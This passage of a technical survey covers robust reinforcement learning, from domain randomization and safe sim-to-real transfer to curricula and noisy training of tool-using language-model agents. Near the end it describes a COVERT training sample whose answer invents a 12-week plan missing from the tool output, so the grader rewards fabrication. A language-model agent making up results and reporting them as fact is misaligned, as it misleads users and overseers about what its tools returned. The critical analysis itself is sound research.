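A robot can fail badly if its training range excludes the real-world value. If the real slip probability is 0.3, the ledge is worth 8 − 17.7 + 2.7 = −7, but a robot trained on slip probabilities of up to 0.1 would still take it.

Offline domain randomization uses records from the real system to choose the distribution of simulator parameters before training. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, analyse a version that fits a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. It chooses the values that maximize

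Σ over recorded steps of log E[P_ξ(s′ | s, a)],

where the expectation E is over parameters ξ drawn from the fitted distribution. The formula favours distributions under which the recorded steps were likely. Fickinger and colleagues prove that, as the data grow, the distribution converges to a single point at the true parameters. Their main assumptions are:

- The real world is one of the possible simulators, and the simulator's probabilities change continuously with its parameters.
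- The search covers a bounded region of parameters.
- The recorded steps are independent samples from the real system.
- Every recorded step has at least some minimum probability under every candidate distribution.
- No other distribution of parameters would explain the data equally well.

Under these assumptions, large errors become increasingly unlikely. If small changes to the fitted distribution also have a limited effect on the likelihood of every step, the estimate converges with probability 1. Some assumptions can be relaxed. For example, the data may come from one long sequence of dependent steps if the sequence's statistics are stable over time.

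The last assumption fails even on the ledge. If the robot slips on 3% of recorded steps, a fixed slip probability of 3% fits the data as well as a spread of probabilities that averages 3%. The formula averages over the parameters separately for each step, so it can find the mean but not the spread. In such cases, Fickinger and colleagues prove only that the estimate approaches the set of distributions that fit equally well. Similarly, records from a dry corridor would contain no information about a wet ledge. And if no simulator in the family matches reality, the method finds the best statistical fit, which may still predict the most important dangers poorly.

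The theorems concern the fitted distribution and do not show how much the policy improves. The earlier argument about averages gives some idea of the improvement. With 100 equally likely simulators, the shortfall can be up to 100 times C, but if fitting gives the true simulator a probability of one half, the limit falls to twice C. The theorems do not establish how much data this would take. Fickinger and colleagues report that DROPO, a 2023 method for fitting the distribution, transferred better than uniform randomization in experiments on standard benchmarks.

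### When reality lies just outside the range

Even a small gap between simulator and reality matters when the agent has to respect a strict safety limit, and this is where it matters most. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a policy trained on randomized simulators breaks the limit, however close every simulator is to reality.

The agent makes one choice between two actions and then stays forever in one of two states. Each step in one state gives a reward of 1 and has a safety cost of 1. The other state has neither. In every simulator, the first action leads to the rewarding state with probability ½ + ε and the second with probability ½. In reality, both probabilities are higher by ε. The table gives the figures for ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, with a cost budget of 50.49.

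| Action | Chance of the paying state, simulated / real | Expected safety cost, simulated / real |
|---|---|---|
| First | 51% / 52% | 50.49 / 51.48 |
| Second | 50% / 51% | 49.50 / 50.49 |

In simulation, the first action earns more and exactly meets the budget, so the randomized policy chooses it. In reality, the first action exceeds the budget, and only the second is safe. The same happens for every ε above 0, up to the ¼ that the example allows.

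The violation is only about 2% of the budget, and it shrinks as ε does. The example therefore shows that a close simulator cannot guarantee that a strict limit holds, but not that randomized policies will break limits badly. The violation occurs because reality lies outside the set of simulators and the policy leaves no margin. Averaging is not the cause, because all the simulators are identical and a policy trained for the worst of them would make the same choice.

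One way to add a margin is to enlarge the uncertainty set and consider the worst case for both reward and safety. *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues, 2023) maximizes worst-case reward while keeping worst-case safety cost within a set limit. Its method collects ordinary experience and then calculates harmful alternatives to each observed next state, so it does not need an adjustable simulator.

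As and colleagues want to keep domain randomization because it is easy to use and runs quickly on parallel simulators. They prove that the real safety cost is at most the average simulated cost plus a term that grows with the mismatch between simulators and reality. Nobody can measure the mismatch without real data, so their algorithm, SPiDR, estimates it from how much the simulators disagree:

1. The agent chooses an action in one randomized simulator.
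2. The program also tries that action from the same state in n other simulators with different parameters.
3. It calculates the variance of the n predicted next states, v(s, a).
4. It adds a penalty to the safety cost, which becomes c(s, a) + λ · v(s, a).
5. An existing algorithm for safe reinforcement learning trains the policy on the increased cost.

The agent then avoids situations where small changes in the physics could greatly change what happens next, such as a fast turn on a floor of uncertain grip. If the penalty is always at least as large as the true mismatch term, and some policy can still meet the budget, the trained policy is safe in reality. As and colleagues prove that a suitable λ makes the penalty large enough with high probability, assuming that reality is close to the average of the simulators and that their predictions vary enough.

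Disagreement between simulators is useful only if they disagree most where they are most wrong, so SPiDR would not reliably fix its own counterexample. The simulators in that example are identical, so their predictions differ only by chance, and the variance is slightly lower for the unsafe action (0.2499) than for the safe one (0.25). With a large n, only λ = 3.96 would produce the safe policy. If λ were smaller, the agent could still sometimes take the unsafe action, and if it were larger, no policy would be within the budget.

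As and colleagues trained policies in simulation and tested them on a remote-controlled race car (five trials per policy) and the four-legged Unitree Go1 robot (ten per policy). SPiDR stayed within the safety budget on both. Ordinary domain randomization met the budget in simulation but greatly exceeded it on the real machines. SPiDR's extra caution also improved performance on the car, because the ordinary policy drove too fast and often overshot its target. On the Go1, the two methods performed about equally well.

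SPiDR also met the budget on all six simulated tasks where the test physics differed from the training physics, while ordinary randomization failed on all six. Eight simulators were enough to keep the policy safe in the three tasks where the researchers varied the number, and using up to 32 added little training time. RAMU, an earlier robust method, did about as well as SPiDR on the standard simulated tasks but worse on the simulated race car. With RAMU, the real Go1 followed commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest, though the researchers had left RAMU's settings at their defaults.

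## Choosing which perturbations to train on, and how strong

A wider training range protects a robot on wet floors but lowers its score on dry ones. Suppose the delivery robot's designer is unsure about the floor and doubles the range of slip probabilities from 0–0.1 to 0–0.2. The mean of p is then 0.1 and the mean of p² is 0.04/3, so the ledge is worth 8 − 5.9 + 0.4 = 2.5 on average. The safe route is worth 4, so the robot learns to take it. If the real slip probability is 2%, the robot earns 4 points per delivery, when it could average about 6.8 on the ledge.

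This caution is correct for the problem the designer set. On a floor with a 20% slip probability, the ledge is worth −2.6, which is 6.6 points less than the safe route. If every real floor had a slip probability of either 2% or 20%, training for the safe route would give a higher average score only if more than about 30% of floors were the slippery kind. Choosing a training range therefore means guessing how common each condition is, and designers often do this without data.

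Strong perturbations, like the strongest adversaries, can also leave the agent too little reward to learn from. Better information about the floor would not remove this problem. Most of the methods below try to reduce it by choosing which settings the agent practises on.

### Widening the range as the agent improves

OpenAI introduced automatic domain randomization in 2019, for a robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's cube. The designer sets a performance threshold, and the program finds the ranges:

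1. Each parameter starts with a range that contains a single value.
2. In some runs, the program fixes one parameter at one end of its range and draws the others at random.
3. After enough runs at that end, it compares the agent's average performance with two thresholds. Above the upper one, it moves that end outwards by a fixed step. Below the lower one, it moves the end back.
4. The agent keeps training on the current ranges throughout.

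The thresholds then determine how cautious the policy becomes. Suppose the slip range starts at 0 and its upper end b rises by 0.01 whenever the robot's average return at p = b is at least 5. At b = 0.05 the average return is 5.1, so b rises to 0.06. There the average return is 4.6, so the range stops growing while the robot still takes the ledge.

With a threshold of 0, the range keeps growing to 0.15, where the safe route earns more on average. The robot switches to that route, earns 4 on every floor and passes every later test, so the range grows to the program's limit. A low threshold can produce the same excess caution as a range that the designer set too wide by hand.

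### Searching for informative settings

*Active Domain Randomization* (Mehta, Diaz and colleagues, 2019) keeps the range fixed and changes how often each setting comes up. Its example is a simulated lunar lander whose main engine strength varies from 8 to 20, with a default of 13. Weaker engines make landing harder, and below 7.5 the task is impossible. Agents trained only on strengths from 8 to 11 did better over the whole range than agents trained uniformly on all of it.

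Designers rarely know in advance which settings are the useful ones, so the method learns to find them:

1. A group of sampling policies proposes settings. Their training includes a term that pushes them apart, so that the proposals vary.
2. The agent runs once in each proposed world and once in a reference world with default settings.
3. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell from a rollout which kind of world produced it.
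4. The sampling policies earn more reward when the discriminator recognizes their worlds more confidently.
5. The agent trains on the rollouts from the proposed worlds.

If the agent acts much the same in a proposed world as in the reference world, the discriminator cannot distinguish them and the search tries other worlds. On the lander, the method sampled engine strengths about evenly for 650,000 steps, then concentrated on strong engines until the agent mastered them, then turned to weak ones. Agents trained this way did nearly as well as those trained on the hand-picked range, while agents trained with uniform sampling failed on weak engines. On a puck-pushing task, uniformly trained agents also lost skills they learned early in training.

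The discriminator detects differences in behaviour, which are only a proxy for what the agent can usefully learn. A world where landing is impossible also produces distinctive rollouts, but the range used for the lander excluded such worlds from the start.

Favouring hard settings can also change which policy is best. The ledge averages 5.15 points over the original range of 0 to 0.1. If the program drew only from the upper half, that average would fall to 3.75 and the robot would learn the safe route. Concentrating on hard cases is harmless if the skill learned from them also works in easy ones, as careful landing probably does, but it hurts performance when easy and hard cases require different actions and the agent cannot tell which one it faces.

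### Regret and impossible worlds

Unsupervised environment design (UED) treats the choice of training worlds, often called levels, as a game. A "teacher" program picks the settings θ of each level, and a "student" agent trains in it. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) points out that domain randomization is the special case in which the teacher assigns every level the same value.

An obvious alternative is a hostile teacher that minimizes the student's return, but such a teacher does best by making the task impossible. Many UED methods therefore use regret, which is the shortfall defined earlier, measured in a training world instead of in reality:

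Regret(π, θ) = J(π*_θ; θ) − J(π; θ),

where π*_θ is the best policy for that world. Suppose the robot always takes the ledge, and the teacher can also wall off both routes, in which case every run ends after 20 steps with a return of −20.

| World | Best possible return | Robot's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry ledge | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Slip probability 0.2 | 4 | −2.6 | 6.6 |
| Both routes walled off | −20 | −20 | 0 |

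A hostile teacher picks the walled-off building, where the robot can learn nothing, while a teacher that maximizes regret picks the slippery ledge, where a better policy than the robot's current one exists. Once the robot learns to avoid the ledge, the regret falls to 0 and the teacher moves on to another world.

In theory, if neither side of this game can improve by changing its strategy alone, the student has a minimax-regret policy, meaning that its largest regret over all the worlds is as small as possible. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, add that such a student can solve every solvable level, provided that no failed run can earn more than a successful one. However, training is not guaranteed to reach this equilibrium. The result also assumes that the teacher knows the regret, which would require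 the best policy for every level.

PAIRED, the method that *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) introduced, estimates regret with a second agent:

1. A generator network builds a level.
2. The student (the "protagonist") and the second agent (the "antagonist") both attempt it.
3. The program subtracts the protagonist's return from the antagonist's to estimate the regret.
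4. The generator and the antagonist learn to increase this difference, and the protagonist learns to reduce it.

An impossible level gives the generator no reward, because the antagonist fails too. In the 2020 experiments, PAIRED agents transferred better to new environments than agents trained with domain randomization or with a generator rewarded only for making the agent fail. Researchers have since tried regret-based training to keep agents from learning the wrong goal.

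### Replay, mutation and learnability

Training a generator is difficult, partly because each level gets a single score, which doesn't show which walls or slopes produced it. Prioritized level replay avoids this problem by drawing levels at random and storing the useful ones. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) describes a loop in which the program, with a fixed probability, replays a stored level and updates its score. Otherwise it draws a new random level, scores it and adds it to the store. ACCEL, a later method, also makes small changes to levels it has just replayed, such as moving an object, and so explores levels similar to the high-scoring ones.

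The score usually comes from the student's value network, which predicts the return from each state. The most common score, positive value loss, averages how far the results exceeded the predictions, counting any shortfall as 0. Another, MaxMC, compares the predictions with the highest return the student has ever had on the level. SFL (sampling for learnability) replaces regret with q(1 − q), where q is the student's success rate on the level. This score is highest at q = 0.5 and zero for levels that the student always or never solves.

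The delivery robot example shows how much these scores can differ. The table covers the case where the value predictions are accurate and PAIRED's antagonist has found the better route.

| Robot and world | True regret | PAIRED | Positive value loss | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the ledge, p = 0.2 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 5.3 | 0.23 |
| Always takes the safe route, dry floor | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
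| Any route, both walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three scores flag the reckless robot, and none flags the impossible building. But only PAIRED's score flags the overcautious robot, because the other two depend on what the robot itself has tried. A robot that always takes the safe route always succeeds and gets exactly the 4 points it expects, so nothing in its record shows that it could have earned 8. Replay methods can therefore miss the points lost to caution, which regret is meant to measure.

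### Criticisms of regret estimates

The accuracy of PAIRED's regret estimate depends on how well its antagonist performs. If both agents fail on a hard but solvable level, the estimated regret is 0, just as on an impossible one. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes the estimate because the antagonist can be left without a learning signal. Chance can also inflate the estimate in some versions, which use the antagonist's best run. An antagonist that happened to cross the slippery ledge safely would raise the estimate from 6.6 to 10.6.

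Mead and colleagues argue that positive value loss measures nearly the wrong thing, since it is high on levels where the student did better than expected, and on hard levels the student tends to do worse than expected. MaxMC needs at least one good run, which is unlikely on the hardest levels. In practice, both scores favour levels that the student already solves often. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that both correlate poorly with learnability.

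Their own estimate, maximised negative advantage, is based on points in a run where the student seemed able to earn more than it finally did. They tested it in mazes with a key and a locked door. In most random mazes the student can ignore the key, so levels that require it are rare. On test mazes that required the key, replay with either of the older scores did extremely poorly, SFL also did poorly, and replay with the new score did much better. The best results came from also training a generator that builds each maze as the student explores it, but training then took about four times as long.

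The new score can be high on an impossible level if the value network is too optimistic, so Mead and colleagues set it to 0 for any level the student has never solved. Feasible levels that the student has not yet solved then also score 0, so the student may never practise them. This brings back a weakness that *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems* finds in learnability. *TRACED* (2025) corrects positive value loss differently, by adding a multiple of the error in predicting the next state. It proves that this tightens the worst-case error of the estimate if the multiple matches certain constants of the problem, which a designer would usually have to guess.

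Even exact regret can be a poor guide to which perturbations to train on. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) describes "regret stagnation", in which randomness or hidden information keeps regret above some level whatever the student does. The delivery robot has this problem if it cannot observe the floor. For slip probabilities from 0 to 0.2, its minimax-regret policy takes the ledge about 38% of the time and has a regret of about 2.5 on both the driest and the wettest floor. The teacher would keep choosing those two floors even though the robot had nothing left to learn from them.

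### Tests on simulated robots

*Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) compares 14 methods of choosing terrain for five simulated four-legged robots. Eight numbers define each terrain, including slope, stair height and gap width. Each method trained the same kind of policy for the same number of steps and was run five times on each robot.

The table gives success rates in per cent for two of the robots. "Random" means random terrain with features a quarter of full size, and "new" means structured terrain, such as regular stairs and trenches, that no method trained on.

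| Training terrain | Go1: random / new | Barkour: random / new |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, full range | 34.9 / 30.2 | 20.9 / 22.3 |
| Always easy (a tenth of full size) | 61.6 / 38.6 | 59.5 / 28.3 |
| Harder after success | 62.3 / 45.8 | 60.1 / 42.8 |
| Prioritized replay | 45.9 / 38.3 | 33.5 / 37.0 |
| ACCEL | 53.7 / 45.1 | 54.7 / 38.3 |
| Learnability | 45.1 / 40.5 | 31.1 / 45.2 |
| PAIRED | 28.9 / 37.3 | 23.0 / 27.1 |

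The "harder after success" method comes from ordinary practice with legged robots and resembles automatic domain randomization. It moves a group of 32 simulated robots to harder terrain when at least half of them succeed, and to easier terrain when they travel less than half the commanded distance. Across the five robots and four sets of test levels, it was best or statistically tied for best in 13 of 20 comparisons, versus 11 for ACCEL and none for uniform randomization.

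Training only on easy terrain did about as well as this curriculum on the random levels, so much of the curriculum's gain there came from its easy start. The random levels were also fairly easy, which favoured training only on easy terrain. On new terrain, the curriculum did better by 7 points on Go1 and more than 14 on Barkour. A designer who tested only on random levels could easily conclude that the harder stages were unnecessary.

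These rankings depend on the training budget and the robot. Success rates on Go1 and Barkour were still rising when training stopped. On Spot, another robot, all 14 methods scored within 4 points of one another on the random levels, and a PAIRED variant led on new terrain.

The learning algorithm can also make a curriculum look worse than it is. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues, 2026) studied Kinetix, a collection of simulated physics tasks. In its most complex setting, prioritized replay kept choosing levels that the agent rarely solved and could learn little from. Meanwhile, the agent's network weights grew and its value predictions became worse at ranking outcomes. Positive value loss is computed from those predictions, so a deteriorating network can also distort the choice of levels.

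One study left the rules for choosing levels unchanged and instead stabilized the network by capping its weights and having it predict a distribution over ranges of value rather than a single number. This improved performance with prioritized replay, ACCEL, SFL and plain domain randomization. When training on the simplest setting was extended from two to five billion steps, the ordinary agent's return declined while the stabilized agent's kept rising. Before narrowing a range or replacing a curriculum, a designer should therefore check whether the network can still learn.

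### The Indoor-Training Effect

The quadruped results cast doubt on the usual engineering practice of making training resemble the conditions of use. Uniform randomization trained agents on exactly the full-strength terrain used in one test, yet it was not among the leading methods on that test for any of the five robots.

Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025) tested the rule directly in *The Indoor-Training Effect*. They trained one agent in a noisy game and another in the same game without the added noise, then tested both in the noisy game. In many cases, the agent trained without the added noise scored higher. They named the effect after a tennis player who learns the strokes indoors, without wind, and then plays better outdoors.

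They built simple grid versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, small enough for a program to list every state and calculate every transition probability. Different layouts, noise levels and opponents gave 60 variants: 33 of Pac-Man, 18 of Pong and 9 of Breakout. To add noise, the program changed the probability p_ij of moving from state i to state j, for a given action, to

(|S| p_ij + δ_ij) / (|S| + Σⱼ δ_ij),

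where |S| is the number of states. Before each game, it drew every δ_ij from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a spread of 0.1 (low noise) or 0.5 (high noise). Moves that the rules forbid then become possible, so a ghost can jump across the board.

The formula does not directly give the strength of this noise, because about half of the draws are negative and a probability cannot be negative. If the program treats negative draws as 0, roughly 4% of moves under low noise and 17% under high noise lead to an arbitrary state.

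Most of the agents stored their values in a table and trained for 1,000 games, and the researchers averaged the results of 500 agents. On the largest Pac-Man layout, agents trained without added noise did better than those trained with it at both noise levels, with two learning algorithms and two ways of exploring. They also did better in the Pong and Breakout comparisons that the paper highlights. The paper graphs the size of the advantage and reports p < 0.001 in the text. With 500 agents, even a small difference can reach that level, so the p-value doesn't measure practical importance.

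The effect also appeared without artificial noise. When tested against ghosts that sometimes teleported, agents trained against randomly moving ghosts did better than agents trained against the teleporting ghosts. In Pong, changing how the opposing paddle moved gave a similar result by a smaller margin. *Look Around!* (2024), an extended version of the paper, adds tests on Pac-Man with DQN, which uses a neural network instead of a table, and reports consistent results.

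### When the effect disappears

The effect had exceptions. On one of the smaller Pac-Man layouts with random ghosts, for example, the agent trained with noise did better. To find out why, Bono and colleagues recorded which state-action pairs each agent had tried and calculated the share that only one of the two agents had tried. This share was larger, on average, in the games where training with noise worked better.

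The correlation between the share and the noise-trained agent's lead was 0.43 in Pac-Man and 0.26 in Pong. (The 2025 version defines the lead the other way round, which would contradict its own averages.) These correlations are modest, so differences in exploration probably explain only part of the effect. The researchers did not change exploration on its own to test whether it was the cause.

They think that if both agents see similar situations, the agent trained without noise learns the rules more easily, but if the noise leads to new situations, the agent trained with it gets practice it needs. In MIT News' *New training approach could help AI agents perform better in uncertain conditions*, Bono compares the second case to a player who uses only the forehand indoors and then needs a backhand outdoors.

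The delivery robot is an example of the second case. If it never slips in training, it learns to take the ledge no matter how long it trains, because without noise it never encounters the danger it needs to learn about.

### What the effect does and does not refute

In the experiments, training in the test conditions did not always produce the better agent. By definition, no policy can have a higher expected return in the noisy game than the best policy for that game, so if agents trained there still lose, they have failed to find it. The results therefore do not show that the best policy for a quiet world is also best for a noisy one. The effect depends on how well an algorithm learns from a limited number of noisy games, and more practice or a better algorithm might remove it.

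The kind of noise matters too. A Pac-Man agent can do little to prepare for a ghost that might land anywhere, so such jumps mostly obscure the consequences of its own moves. But an agent can learn to respond better to a weak motor or a slippery ledge. The "indoor" games also had a lot of randomness, since the ghosts still moved at random. All the tests used small games, so they are weak evidence about robots.

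*Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) reports that NoisyAgent's scheduled noise improved the results of language-model agents in both noisy and clean tests. Bono and colleagues compared training entirely with the added noise and entirely without it, but did not test the compromise used in terrain curricula, in which the agent first learns the task under easy conditions and then faces stronger disturbances as it improves.

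## Perturbed training for language-model agents that use tools

A language-model agent that answers an airline's customers may have to deal with customers who leave out details, booking systems that time out, and tools with nearly the same name. Three studies from 2026 deliberately trained agents on such problems. All three report gains, but their results support different amounts of noise in training, and their scoring rules reward different responses when a tool fails.

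### Requests, tools and errors as parts of an MDP

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes tool use as a partially observable MDP. The hidden state contains what the user really wants, how each tool works and whether each online service is running. The agent observes only text: the conversation, the names and descriptions of the tools, and the output of earlier calls. An action is a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and arguments. The transition function is how the software responds, such as by changing a booking or returning an error. The reward depends on whether the agent made the right call, and in a real business it could also depend on cost and speed.

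*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how noise changes a single request. A customer asks exactly how many suitcases their reservation allows. The agent looks up the reservation, an economy flight from Chicago to Philadelphia, and the tool returns an allowance of one bag. The table shows perturbed versions of this exchange. The last two rows use perturbations from AgentRobustBench.

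| Part changed | Kind of noise | What the agent meets |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Ambiguous | The customer doesn't mention a reservation |
| Request | Inconsistent | The customer thinks the limit is either one or three |
| Request | Redundant | The customer asks the same question twice |
| Request | Topic drift | The customer also asks about meals and aisle seats |
| Request | Boundary probing | The customer asks how to avoid the fee for an extra bag |
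| Tool output | Failure | "Service unavailable" |
| Tool output | Incomplete | The cabin class is missing |
| Tool output | Erroneous | First class, three bags |
| Tool output | Misleading | A note that passengers on similar routes can often bring more |
| Tool output | Redundant | Log numbers and time stamps surround the answer |
| Available tools | Distractor | A second tool has the same name but the wrong parameters |
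| Tool labels | Misleading price | The customer wants the cheapest option, and a tool with "Budget" in its name costs more |

An error message can represent two different perturbations. The transition changed if the software never ran the call, but only the observation changed if the software ran the call and a program then replaced the reply. The difference doesn't matter when an agent looks up a baggage allowance, but it does when the agent issues a refund, because an agent that retries after a false error message may pay the customer twice.

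Zhou and colleagues class misleading prices as reward perturbations, but the benchmark changes the request, the tool descriptions and the list of tools, then checks whether the agent chose correctly. It doesn't charge the agent for an expensive tool. In this report's terms, the changes combine observation and action perturbations with a new condition in the task.

### How AgentNoiseBench creates its noise

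Wang and colleagues studied large logs of conversations between users and agents to find problems that were common and damaging. They added these problems to existing benchmarks, including τ²-bench and VitaBench, which simulates food delivery, in-store services and travel.

A language model, G, rewrites each clean request or tool output x. The researchers leave the model itself unchanged and search for the written instructions θ that do the most damage:

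maximize over θ the performance loss of a reference agent on G(x; θ), provided that the task stays solvable.

The reference agent is a strong model such as OpenAI's o3. After the search, every tested agent faces noise generated from the same instructions. The noise is therefore of a realistic type but adversarially strong, so the scores do not estimate how often an agent would fail in ordinary use.

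Across 24 models, accuracy fell by an average of 20.8% of its clean value. Tool noise did more harm than user noise. On τ²-bench, GPT-5.2 succeeded on 81% of clean attempts, 72% with user noise and 61% with tool noise. The figures for the older GPT-4.1 were 56%, 50% and 30%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can often work out what a garbled request means, but cannot infer the contents of a booking it has not seen. In most areas, models that reason at length before acting did not keep a larger share of their clean scores than other models did. They often treated the noise as meaningful and built explanations around it.

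The rule that every task must stay solvable is hard to enforce. If the tool wrongly reports three bags in first class, the agent can succeed only when another source or a repeated call gives the true figure.

Some of the detailed results also look unreliable. In the airline tasks, all 16 models listed have the same score under boundary probing as in the clean condition, to the decimal. Separate runs would be very unlikely to produce this, so the noise may not have been applied, or the table may repeat the clean column.

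### NoisyAgent: mixing clean and noisy practice

NoisyAgent, the method in *Learning to Act under Noise*, adds noise to GSPO, a relative of the GRPO algorithm described earlier. It works as follows:

1. The agent attempts each task many times. At first all the attempts are clean, and later the program perturbs up to half of them.
2. In a perturbed attempt, a language model makes the simulated user vague, contradictory or wordy, or alters some of the tools' replies. The goal of the task stays the same.
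3. The program normalizes the rewards of clean and noisy attempts separately.
4. It subtracts the success rate with noise from the success rate without it. If this gap is below 0.05 for some kind of noise, that noise becomes more severe and more frequent.

Normalizing clean and noisy attempts separately matters because noisy attempts fail more often. For example, an agent might succeed in 12 of 16 clean attempts at a task but only 4 of 16 noisy ones.

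| Attempt | Weight, all 32 normalized together | Weight, normalized separately |
|---|---|---|
| Clean success | +1 | +0.58 |
| Clean failure | −1 | −1.73 |
| Noisy success | +1 | +1.73 |
| Noisy failure | −1 | −0.58 |

When the program normalizes all 32 attempts together, the weights of the noisy attempts add up to −8 and those of the clean attempts to +8. Part of each update then reflects which attempts had noise, and the agent cannot control that. When the program normalizes the two groups separately, the weights in each group add up to 0, and a rare success under noise counts three times as much as a clean success.

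The 0.05 rule, like the sim-to-real gap, can be misleading when an agent performs poorly. An agent that solves only 4% of clean tasks can lose at most 4 points to noise, so the rule would make its practice harder even though it has learned very little. Averaging over easier tasks reduces this risk.

The researchers trained two open language models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, and tested them on AgentNoiseBench and on the clean versions of the same benchmarks. The table gives success rates in per cent for Qwen3-32B, averaged over four attempts per task. "GSPO" means training without noise.

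| Area | Noisy test: GSPO | Noisy test: NoisyAgent | Clean test: GSPO | Clean test: NoisyAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 37.7 | 43.2 | 58.6 | 60.3 |
| Airline | 39.0 | 46.0 | 46.5 | 49.5 |
| Telecommunications | 39.3 | 43.4 | 43.9 | 45.4 |
| Food delivery | 23.8 | 28.8 | 27.3 | 29.0 |
| In-store services | 17.5 | 22.0 | 30.5 | 32.3 |
| Travel | 7.5 | 9.5 | 9.0 | 9.8 |

NoisyAgent did better in every area, with or without noise. The gains on clean tests are small, at most 3 points. In retail, which has 114 tasks, the gain under noise is 25 more successes in 456 attempts. Noise still lowers the NoisyAgent model's retail score by 17.1 points, compared with 20.8 for GSPO, so most of the drop remains.

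The smaller model, Qwen3-8B, seems to have learned from NoisyAgent training to handle noisy tasks with fewer tool calls. On noisy retail tasks, the untrained model made 13.9 calls per conversation, the GSPO version 13.7 and the NoisyAgent version 11.4. On clean tasks, all three made about 7. In one noisy conversation, a customer wanted to return a keyboard and a mouse from two different orders. The untrained model gathered the information it needed, but then recommended desk lamps and never filed the returns. The NoisyAgent model filed both returns as soon as the customer confirmed them.

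This pattern accounted for 78% of the 23 tasks that NoisyAgent solved and the untrained model failed under noise. The researchers interpret it as a failure to move from understanding to action. But the comparison is with an untrained model, so ordinary training without noise might have fixed many of the same failures.

### How much noise is too much

An ablation, which removes one part of a method at a time, shows that the amount of noise matters more than the schedule. The table gives Qwen3-8B's success rates (%) on food delivery.

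| Training | Noisy test | Clean test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8 | 13.8 |
| No noise | 16.0 | 21.3 |
| Noise in every rollout | 13.3 | 14.8 |
| Clean and noisy rollouts, fixed noise level | 20.0 | 21.5 |
| Full method | 21.5 | 22.3 |

Perturbing every rollout eliminated nearly all the benefit of training, even on the noisy test. Mixing clean and noisy rollouts at a fixed noise level gave most of the gain, and the schedule added only 1.5 points. The comparison may exaggerate the harm of perturbing every rollout, because the schedule depends on the gap in success between clean and noisy rollouts, which can't be measured without clean ones.

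*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) found a similar limit with a simpler perturbation. During training, tool calls randomly returned a message that the tool was unavailable. A model with 3 billion parameters learned about as well as usual when up to 5% of calls failed, but did clearly worse at high failure rates. The paper's explanation is that too few attempts succeeded to provide a useful reward. Strong adversaries stop simulated robots from learning in much the same way.

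### COVERT: keeping the correct answer fixed

In NoisyAgent, a trained language model scores each attempt against a list of criteria. *Controllable and Verifiable Tool-Use Data Synthesis for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces COVERT, a system designed to make more of the scoring exact. COVERT starts with language models generating simple tasks, each with one tool, one correct call and one correct answer. Two programs check the format and the arguments, and another language model checks that the call and the answer make sense.

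COVERT then perturbs everything around the correct call. Suppose that the task is to look up Tesla's share price.

| Perturbation | Example | Correct behaviour | Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distractor tools | Similar but unhelpful tools appear | Same call, same answer | Program |
| Rewritten request | The user describes Tesla without naming it | Same call, same answer | Program |
| New format | The price arrives in a different layout | Same call, same answer | Program |
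| Noisy output | The price is buried in a long system log | Same call, same answer | Program |
| Erroneous output | "Connection error" | Report the problem | Language model |
| Problematic request | A required detail is missing | Ask for it | Language model |

The reward is a weighted sum of two scores, each 0 or 1 for a single call. One measures whether the call is well formed, and the other whether the agent did the right thing. In longer conversations, the second score is an average over the turns in which the agent uses a tool.

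Xu, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters and tested them on two tool-calling benchmarks, BFCL v3 (a version of the benchmark mentioned earlier) and ACEBench. The tools in these benchmarks differ from the training tools in both subject and structure. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after training.

| Test | 7B: before / after | 14B: before / after |
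|---|---|---|
| BFCL v3, overall | 54.1 / 57.2 | 56.5 / 59.9 |
| No tool fits the request | 67.9 / 80.1 | 69.3 / 81.2 |
| A tool fits the request | 72.2 / 72.2 | 83.3 / 72.2 |
| Multi-turn tasks | 10.0 / 8.8 | 15.6 / 14.9 |
| ACEBench, overall | 42.6 / 51.2 | 53.0 / 59.3 |
| Special cases, such as faulty input | 36.5 / 50.7 | 68.6 / 70.4 |
| Agent tasks | 10.2 / 9.2 | 14.0 / 13.0 |

The models became much better at recognizing when no tool fits. The larger one also became less likely to call a tool that does fit. That loss is probably only two tasks, since its scores in that category change in steps of one eighteenth. Scores on eight tests of general abilities, such as mathematics and coding, barely changed.

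The slight losses on multi-turn and agent tasks probably stem from the training world, which returns a stored reply when the agent makes the expected call and a generic error otherwise. It has no database that changes between steps, so the agent cannot practise repairing an earlier mistake or reaching the goal by another route. Prior supervised training on 1.5 million example conversations helped with this. The 14B model that received both kinds of training scored 18.8% on BFCL's multi-turn tasks and 62.1% overall.

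The study cannot show how much the perturbations contributed. It compares COVERT with the original models and with supervised training, but not with reinforcement learning on the same simple tasks without perturbations. Part of the gain may come simply from practising tool calls.

Keeping the correct answer fixed can also create bad training examples. In one published sample, a user asks for an editorial calendar and gives all the details needed for a correct tool call. The tool then returns only maintenance notices, apparently because the pipeline's perturbation removed the information the answer needed. The sample answer still announces a 12-week plan with 36 posts and eight guest slots, none of which appear in the notices. A verifier that treats this answer as correct would reward the agent for making things up.

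### AgentRobustBench and errors the agent never practised

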